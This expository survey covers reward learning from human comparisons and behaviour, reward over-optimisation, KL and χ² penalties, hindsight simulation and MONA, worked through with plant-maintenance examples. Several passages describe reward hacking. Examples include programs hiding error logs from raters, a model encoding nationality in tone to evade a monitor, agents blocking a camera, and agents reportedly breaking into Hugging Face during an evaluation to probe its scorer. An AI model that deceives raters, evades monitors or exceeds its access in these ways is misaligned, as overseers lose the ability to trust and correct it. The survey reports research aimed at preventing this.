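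An earlier sign of damage can help much more than a better algorithm. Suppose a probe can detect corrosion after 50 steps, in 15% of untreated parts and 10% of treated ones, and one corroded part in ten later fails. The failure rates are still 1.5% and 1%, but detecting the difference in corrosion takes only about 700 parts under each choice, each watched for 50 steps. The plant must also estimate how often corrosion leads to failure, but it can use all its corroded parts for this, whatever their history. This method works only if the treatment prevents failures by preventing corrosion. If it also prevents a crack that the probe can't detect, the program will underestimate the treatment's benefit.

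### How much data a long horizon requires

Park and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that the difficulty of long horizons can be overcome. The strongest known guarantees apply to problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the probabilities of moving between states are the same at every step and the total reward of an episode stays within a fixed range however long the episode is. In these problems, the number of episodes a suitable learner needs grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the horizon.

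Both assumptions greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. One machine life of 515 steps can provide hundreds of observations of the same process if the probabilities are the same at every step, but if they can change, each life provides only one observation of each step's probabilities, and the number of lives required grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. The limit on total reward keeps the range of possible returns from growing with the length of the episode. Without it, a horizon ten times as long could make that range ten times as wide, and measuring an average to the same absolute accuracy could take a hundred times as many episodes.

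A plant where parts pass through four visible levels of wear may come close to meeting these conditions. In the hidden-damage example, the total reward is bounded, but the state has to record how many steps have passed since the omission. That adds about 515 states, each occurring at most once in the life of a part. The guarantees get weaker as the number of states grows, so a long delay still weakens them.

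The guarantees also assume that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and explores systematically. They don't cover the neural networks that Park and colleagues tested, or a program that can only study old records. They don't make rare failures easier to learn from either, because telling a 1% failure rate from a 1.5% rate requires observing as many part lifetimes whether the parts fail after five steps or five hundred.

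## How a reward is learned and how its errors grow under optimisation

An owner who can't say what a breakdown costs may be able to say which of two weeks at the plant went better. Reward learning turns judgements like this into a reward function, or infers one from the behaviour of people who do the job. The learned reward nearly always contains errors. Training then steers the policy towards situations where the learned reward is too high, so an error that is barely noticeable in the data can have a large effect on what the policy does.

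### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play video games and control simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. A person watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict rewards that fit all the judgements so far. As the policy acted, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the total predicted reward.

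The fit relies on a formula for the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$. If $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of a clip, and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the judgements people gave as probable as possible. Raters never assign numbers, but if they prefer a smooth restart to a grinding one 95 times in 100, the fitted totals differ by about 3.

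Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and saw less than 1% of what the programs did. This was enough for the programs to learn most of the tasks.

The formula has no discounting, so it treats a rater as indifferent to when something happens within a clip. The timing hardly matters over two seconds, but it would matter a great deal over 515 steps, as would the rater's inability to see a failure that comes after the clip ends.

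### Fitting a reward to behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from people's behaviour. For example, a plant's service records show how the crew acted in each situation, and the program looks for a reward that would explain those actions. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses the three most common such models.

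Under the optimality model, people always take the best action. If a crew treats every part at a cost of 25 and doesn't discount future costs, a failure must cost at least 25. But the records fit a failure cost of 26 as well as one of a million.

Under the Boltzmann model, people make mistakes but make worse ones less often. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the action's value under the best policy and β measures how reliably people choose well. If a crew treats nine parts in ten, β times the difference in value between treating and not treating is ln 9, or about 2.2. If β is 0.1, treating is better by 22 and the penalty for a failure is 47. If β is 0.01, treating is better by 220 and the penalty is 245.

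Both answers rank treating above omitting, and Skalse and Abate prove in general that a wrong β doesn't change the ranking of policies. Their rankings differ only when something changes, such as the price of a treatment rising to 100.

The third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their return plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Skalse and Abate find that it is more robust than the optimality model and less robust than the Boltzmann model. The optimality model is not robust to any departure from its assumption. The Boltzmann model identifies the best policy as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. A crew that usually skips a worthwhile treatment breaks this condition, so the program would infer that the treatment isn't worthwhile.

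### Why many rewards fit the same data

Even unlimited data wouldn't determine a unique reward. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals in a comparison equally, so no comparison can reveal it. The constant can still matter later, when the program compares runs of different lengths. An extra 0.1 per step adds 51.5 to the total for a part that lasts 515 steps longer, which is enough to change the decision about a treatment that lowers the total by 25.

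Records of behaviour leave more uncertainty about the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. One of these changes multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Another, potential shaping, adds the safe bonuses that Ng and colleagues identified, which are $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where Φ is any fixed score of the states.

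The remaining change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. Suppose one skipped check in ten leads to a failure on the next step, and failures have no other cause. A penalty of 1,000 for each failure then has the same average effect as a penalty of 100 for each skipped check, so the crew's choices cannot show which one the crew has in mind. In a plant where one skipped check in five leads to a failure, the penalty for failures averages 200 per skipped check, while the penalty for skipping is still 100.

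### Assuming the wrong discount factor

Under the Boltzmann model, a crew that treats parts half the time is indifferent between treating them and skipping the treatment. If the crew's discount factor is 0.999, a failure 515 steps away must cost about 42. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers a cost of about 4,400 from the same records.

For failures after exactly 515 steps, the program still makes the same choices as the crew, because the steeper discount cancels the larger penalty. But to prevent a failure after 100 steps, the program would give up as much as about 1,600, although prevention is worth only about 38 to the crew.

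In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong best policy, but they presumed that a nearly correct one would lead to nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that nothing guarantees this, however small the error. Potential shaping explains why. If the program assumes $\gamma_1$ and the crew's real discount factor is $\gamma_2$, then

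$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

The program can't rule out a reward that includes the left-hand side, because the left-hand side has no effect on behaviour under $\gamma_1$. Under $\gamma_2$ the bracket has no effect either, but the last term is an extra reward for arriving in $s'$. Suppose the discount factors differ by 0.001 and Φ gives a badly worn machine a score of a million. The learned reward then adds 1,000 for every step that leaves the machine badly worn.

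Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale where 0 means two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. The error from a wrong discount factor can reach 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

This is a worst case. A program that prefers small or simple rewards is unlikely to choose a score of a million, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward. They also point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so a designer can't easily look up the right discount factor.

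### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Suppose a crew can clear a jam in two ways, by stopping the machine first or by reaching in while it runs. Stopping has a true reward of 0. Reaching in has a true reward of −40, because of the injuries, but its learned reward is +10, an overestimate of 50. Reaching in accounts for 0.1% of the recorded cases, and the learned reward is correct for all the others. The average error in the data is 0.001 × 50, or 0.05.

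The best policy under the learned reward is to reach into the running machine at every jam. The learned reward for doing this is 10 per jam, but the true reward is −40. The average error under this policy is therefore 50, a thousand times the average error of 0.05 in the data. Testing the learned reward on new records from the same crew wouldn't reveal the problem, because the average error on those records would also be about 0.05.

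A low average error does limit the damage if the data cover everything well enough. Suppose every action in every state makes up at least a share $d$ of the data, and the average size of the error is ε. No single action can then have an error larger than $\varepsilon/d$, because its share of the average alone would exceed ε. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best available one, judged by the true reward. The policy that is best for the learned reward has

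$$\text{regret per step} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{d}$$

The factor of 2 arises because the learned reward can be too high for what the policy does and also too low for what it should have done. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 2β and 0, where β is positive. The learned reward is β for both, so each error is β, but a policy that picks the second action loses 2β.

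If the rarest action makes up 0.1% of the data, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 per step requires an average error of at most 0.0005, a hundredth of the error in the jam example. An engineer can calculate this threshold only after learning how often the rarest action occurs in the data. If the engineer fixes the threshold at 0.0005 beforehand, a reward learned from data in which reaching in makes up one case in 100,000 will pass, and the resulting policy will still reach in every time.

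In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that, in problems with many steps, a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret for any given data distribution that covers every state and action. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are data distributions under which a reward with that error leads to a policy with high regret. They also prove that this can still happen when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

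Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that depends on the policy as well as on the data. It applies to single decisions, such as one answer from a language model. The average learned and true rewards of a policy differ by at most

$$C \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error in the data}}$$

where $C$ is 1 if the policy behaves exactly as the data do and grows as it favours actions that are rare in them. In the jam example, the square root of the mean squared error is about 1.58. For the policy that always reaches in, $C$ is about 31.6, and the product is 50, exactly the true discrepancy. For a policy that reaches in 1% of the time, $C$ is only about 1.04. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, there is no bound at all.

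A better learning algorithm can't remove this dependence on coverage in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every learner, some true reward forces a regret of the order of

$$\sqrt{C'\varepsilon'} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C' \log|\mathcal F|}{N}}$$

Here $C'$ measures how poor the coverage is, $\varepsilon'$ is the error of the best reward the learner can represent, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate rewards, and $N$ is the amount of data. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

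Errors in the reward add up over long horizons. According to *Dual-Frontier*, if the reward is wrong by at most ε on every step, the return over $H$ steps is wrong by at most $H\varepsilon$, as long as the program predicts the machine's behaviour correctly. An error of 0.05 on each of 515 steps adds up to 25.75, slightly more than the price of the treatment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a regret bound for rewards inferred from behaviour, which contains the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that multiplies errors in one-step learning.

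### What a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour changes

The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the data. The most common measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes its actions than the old one did. If λ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi_0$ the old policy, then the best policy for a single decision is

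$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

In the jam example, where the learned reward for reaching in is 10, the results are as follows.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | How often the policy reaches in |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

A strong enough penalty prevents most of the harm here, but it never brings the rate below the crew's own 0.1%. It would also suppress a rare improvement just as much, such as a new and harmless way of clearing jams that appeared in 0.1% of the records and had a true value of 10. No fixed strength is safe against all errors. With λ at 2 and a learned reward of 30 instead of 10, the policy reaches in almost every time.

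### Over-optimisation in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against a learned reward before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons that the large one had labelled.

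Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

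The constants α and β depend on the method and the size of the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and optimising past that point makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000.

Best-of-$n$ would have the same problem in the jam example, because it picks the dangerous method whenever that method is among the $n$ suggestions. This happens in 1.6% of cases when $n$ is 16 and in 63% when $n$ is 1,000.

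Gao and colleagues conclude from the fall in the gold score that the proxy's errors cannot be independent, normally distributed noise. If they were, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise, just more slowly than the proxy score. Large errors on rare answers, as in the jam example, could produce such a fall.

More training data and larger proxies improved the results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score the model reached at a given divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

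*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that fit a language model directly to human preferences without training a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4, another language model, to judge the outputs, and the reinforcement learning formula fit the results well. A quadratic in $d$, like the best-of-$n$ formula, fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

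Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

At that rate, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about $10^{12}$ comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the best gains closely and far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$, though $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

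The rule implies that the limit $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$. For 1,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 6.9, which is also the KL divergence of a policy that always chooses an action that makes up 0.1% of the data. Taken literally, the rule would therefore allow the policy that always reaches into the running machine. Aouad and colleagues study the average gain when true rewards follow a normal distribution, not protection against rare disasters, so this doesn't contradict their result.

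Current AI agents also pursue high scores in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, a report on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

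### When small changes add up

A language model that answers a single question gets its score at once, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also covers tasks where the effects of actions build up over time. In one, a program gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises keeping the cost of insulin low. In another, a program sets the level of lockdown in a simulated epidemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. People wrote both proxies by hand, but the paper's theory also applies to learned rewards.

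Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one in the situations a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. A plant's existing crew is a natural base policy, so this definition sets a useful minimum standard, which is that a learned policy should do at least as well as the crew on the true reward.

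The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Policy | Glucose control (thousands) | Epidemic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, both programs did much worse than the base policy. The usual penalty, which compares the learned and base policies' action probabilities in each state, prevented this but brought almost no improvement. The other penalty compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. It achieved most of the possible gain in glucose control but little of the possible gain in the epidemic, where the best result, −10.24, came from a penalty on states alone.

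The penalty on actions fails because small changes can accumulate. A program that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In maintenance, suppose a crew skips 1% of its lubrications and a part fails if the crew skips ten or more in 515 steps. About 4% of parts then fail. A policy that skips 3% has an average KL divergence from the crew's behaviour of only about 0.013 per step, but about 95% of its parts fail. A penalty on states would reflect the change, because badly worn parts would go from rare to normal.

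Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for the second kind of penalty. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's improvement over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

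Here $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy shifts towards behaviour that is rare under the base policy. The guarantee requires that the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy does.

For a single decision and a correlation of 0.95, a policy that always takes an action that the base policy takes 0.1% of the time must improve the proxy by about 9.9 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. If the policy takes that action only 1% of the time, an improvement of less than 0.1 standard deviations is enough.

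The experiments make the method look somewhat easier to use than it is. For each kind of penalty, the table reports the strength that gave the best true reward, which a plant couldn't find without already knowing the true reward. The strength recommended by the theory depends on the correlation $r$, which a plant also wouldn't know but could estimate by having experts carefully assess a sample of ordinary operation.

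### Pessimism, ensembles and fresh labels

A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of an action's reward when it has little evidence about that action. Suppose each record of a jam comes with a rating whose random error has a standard deviation of 100. In about ten of 10,000 records, someone reaches in, so the average rating for reaching in has a standard error of about 32. If the program subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, the estimate for reaching in drops from +10 to about −53 and the estimate for stopping drops from 0 to −2, so the program stops the machine.

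Using a pessimistic estimate works when the overestimate comes from bad luck in a small sample. If all the raters overlook the danger, more data reduces the standard error without correcting the mistake. With a million records, the standard error falls to about 3 and the pessimistic estimate for reaching in is about +4, so the program reaches in.

The theoretical case for pessimism is good. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail even when the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough for a pessimistic policy to succeed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* derives an upper bound on the regret of a pessimistic method and a lower bound for all learners, and the main terms of the upper bound depend on coverage in the same way as the lower bound. Other methods therefore can't do fundamentally better in the worst case, but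 the pessimistic one still does worse when coverage is poor.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward predictors, called an ensemble, and check where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues trained each predictor on a random sample of the judgements, drawn with replacement. If only one of 1,000 judgements involves reaching in, about 37% of the samples will miss it, and the predictors trained on them may well disagree with the rest. But predictors trained on judgements from the same mistaken raters will agree and still be wrong. Aouad and colleagues report that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

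Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among their reward predictors to choose which clips to show people, and found that this made the results worse on some tasks. But they report that collecting new judgements throughout training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Fresh labels help in the jam example because, once the policy reaches in every time, new clips show little else, and an error that used to add 0.05 to the average now adds 50. Correcting the reward this way takes only the raters' time in a simulator, but in a real plant people may get hurt before the raters can correct it. The correction also depends on raters recognising the danger when they see it, and a skipped treatment looks harmless for 515 steps.

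## Feedback given before the consequences arrive

When a consequence is delayed, raters have to judge the action before its effect exists.

Suppose a step in the treatment example lasts a day, so an untreated part fails after about 17 months, at a cost of 1,000. Raters compare records that each cover one month. Whenever they compare a treated part with an untreated one, neither has failed and the untreated part is 25 cheaper, so a careful rater always prefers the record without treatment.

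More comparisons of this kind only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. After 100 verdicts that all favour omission, a statistician could be 95% confident that raters would favour treatment in less than about 3% of such pairs. After 10,000 such verdicts, the figure drops to 0.03%. An ensemble of reward predictors would consistently score omission higher, and a pessimistic learner would have plenty of data supporting that ranking.

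### Three things a rater may be judging

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters compare the total reward within each record. A rater might instead judge what is likely to happen later, or whether the crew did the right thing. These judgements lead to different rewards. The table shows the scores in the treatment example, without discounting.

| What the rater judges | Treat | Omit |
|---|---:|---:|
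| Costs during the month | −25 | 0 |
| Expected total cost, if the rater knows the part will fail | −25 | −1,000 |
| Expected total cost, if the rater puts the chance of failure at 1% | −25 | −10 |
| How far the action falls short of the best one | 0 | −975 |

A reward based on costs so far is accurate but incomplete, because it includes the right price for a treatment but no information about failures. If the plant adds records that include failures, the program can learn a penalty from them, but it must then solve the credit assignment problem to connect that penalty with the omitted treatment.

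A reward based on expected costs already includes the delayed failure, but only as the rater estimates it. Raters who put the chance of failure above 2.5% will favour treatment, and the rest will favour omission. If the program adds these scores up over time, it can also count the same failure repeatedly. If raters who know about the omission mark the part down by 1,000 every day for 515 days, the total will be 515,000, and the program would pay far too much to prevent a failure that costs 1,000.

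*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Knox and colleagues that models human feedback as a judgment of whether each action was right. The best action scores zero and every other action scores below zero. Adding up these scores does no harm as long as the best action scores exactly zero. But comparisons between records of equal length don't determine the zero point, so a correct action might score +1 instead. A repair split into 40 correct steps would then earn 40, while the same repair in 10 steps would earn 10.

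A program can avoid both problems by choosing the highest-scoring action at each step and ignoring later scores, but it then depends entirely on how well the raters foresee consequences.

### Showing raters a simulated future

A program can also influence what raters expect. A shopping chatbot that makes customers optimistic will get good ratings at the end of the conversation, even if the product turns out to be unsuitable. *RLHS*, short for "Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation" (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proposes showing raters what happened next before they judge. Waiting for real consequences could be slow or harmful, so a language model simulates them.

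In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a customer needs a television or other product with a particular feature, and only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. The researchers score the outcome with a measure they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product bought lacks the feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price paid. A large language model played the customers and raters, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Some chatbots learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and others from ratings given after the customer found out whether the purchase had the feature.

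One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. At least 71% of its customers must therefore have bought a product without the feature they needed. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one. Participants shopped for an item that had to meet a set requirement, and they rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it.

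| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Immediately after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. Their ratings of the two differed only after they learned the outcome. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a serious fault, although the participants weren't spending their own money and the chatbots' answers were prepared in advance.

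The method doesn't need a perfect simulator. The simulator is never given the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot gains nothing by sounding optimistic. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, true utility still reached 0.12.

With hindsight, however, the customer learns only about the chosen product. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement and had no reason to complain.

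### How far ahead the simulation must look

Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see $N$ steps of the future, the error in the estimated difference between two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards. The bound shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, but very slowly if γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.999 and a failure cost of 1,000, treating the part is better by about 572. After 30 days, the bound is about 970,000. It falls below 572 only after about 7,460 days, or 20 years.

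The bound is loose because it allows for a failure on every later day. In the treatment example, a simulation that runs past day 515 would be enough, but the designer would have to know to run it that long, and the simulator would have to include the damage. If the simulator models the coating as decoration, raters will see an intact part after two years and prefer omission even more confidently. This was hardly an issue in the shopping experiment, because the outcome depended on a list of product features that the experimenters had written.

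Chance can also mislead raters who see only one simulated future for each part. Suppose one untreated part in ten fails. In nine comparisons out of ten, the untreated part survives and is 25 cheaper, so raters prefer skipping treatment. If the program credits each verdict to the action, as Liang and colleagues credit it to the chatbot's answers, the Bradley-Terry formula scores skipping treatment higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Yet skipping treatment costs 100 on average, while treatment costs 25. Raters could avoid this mistake if they saw the average cost of several hundred simulated futures.

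### Raters who can't see what the program did

Simulating the future doesn't help much if raters are wrong about the present. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happens and fill in the rest from their beliefs. If the training method assumes they see everything, the program learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

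Suppose the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best, and a truly best policy looks worse to them. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy raters prefer must then show at least one of two faults compared with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, it looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up some real value so that raters underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

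In one of the paper's examples, a program installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the user assumes that a missing message means the program never attempted the installation, the program learns to attempt it and hide any errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the user suspects that the program skipped the job, the program learns to produce a long log that the user would rather not read.

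A maintenance program could do the same by skipping an inspection that would reveal wear, or by repeatedly opening a sealed housing to show that the bearing inside is healthy.

A designer who knew exactly what raters believe could allow for it, but that may not be enough. Suppose raters see "no alarm" for both sound and damaged parts, and believe that one such part in ten is damaged. Their verdicts then depend only on

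$$0.9\,v_{\text{sound}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{damaged}}$$

where $v$ is the value they attach to each condition. If the average is −100, a sound part might be worth 0 and a damaged one −1,000, or both might be worth −100. Unless some other record separates the two conditions, no amount of data will show whether the raters mind the damage. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and give an exact condition for when it disappears.

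Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for raters' beliefs in four small simulated cases. The usual method failed in all four. A method given the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted that the feedback in that case would be ambiguous.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea in theory. It proposes assigning feedback to what the rater believes the program did, instead of what it did. If a false entry in the service log convinces a rater that the crew treated the part, the rater's approval counts in favour of treating the part. Finding out what raters believe is difficult, and the paper shows the benefit only in toy examples.

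### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, take a different approach to delayed consequences. They let an overseer look ahead and stop the program from doing so. Their method, MONA, is short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, the program chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help or harm later on. Later rewards don't enter the formula.

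In the treatment example, the immediate reward for treating is −25, and an overseer who understands corrosion gives skipping treatment an approval of −1,000. The program treats the part straight away. Nobody has to wait for a failure, and the program doesn't have to trace one back through 515 steps.

MONA is mainly meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Suppose a program could disconnect a vibration sensor today so that the plant wouldn't record a failure next year. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reinforce this action because it increases later reward. Under MONA, the program has an incentive to disconnect the sensor only if doing so brings an immediate reward or the overseer's approval. The program still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks.

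Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. Ordinary training produced trivially easy tests and code that passed them without solving the task. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests. They had told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the result harder to apply to ordinary use.

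In another environment, a model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from its own summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in this artificial data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

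Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. They once reversed the penalty by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used the tone of the summary.

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the program can block the camera with one box and then push in two. Programs that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but programs trained with MONA didn't.

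*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the original team's released results for a neural network version. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best run with this overseer also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may reflect too little training more than a fault in the overseer.

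### What approval can miss

The main drawback of MONA is that the program won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Suppose that running a pump briefly at high speed each week costs 5 and prevents a failure a year later, for reasons nobody has worked out. Ordinary reinforcement learning might discover this from the plant's records. A MONA program would never do it, because no approval would offset the cost of 5.

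The same applies to harm the overseer overlooks. If the overseer thinks the coating is decorative, a MONA program will skip every treatment, even after parts begin to fail, until the overseer changes the approvals.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approvals equal the future value of following an expert's policy, the MONA policy is at least as good as the expert's. If the approvals equal the future value of following the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. An overseer who could predict the long-term results of a plant crew's work could therefore use MONA to improve on the crew. But predicting those results is the original problem, and under MONA the overseer has to solve it instead of the program.

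Farquhar and colleagues object that basing approval on what happens after the action, as RLHS does, can bring reward hacking back. In the loan task, they let a separate, unchanging model make the decision and used the result to score the summary. The summariser learned to convey nationality to that model through its tone. They see RLHS as a remedy for flattery and other one-step hacks, and expect an overseer's predictions to be safer for very capable systems.

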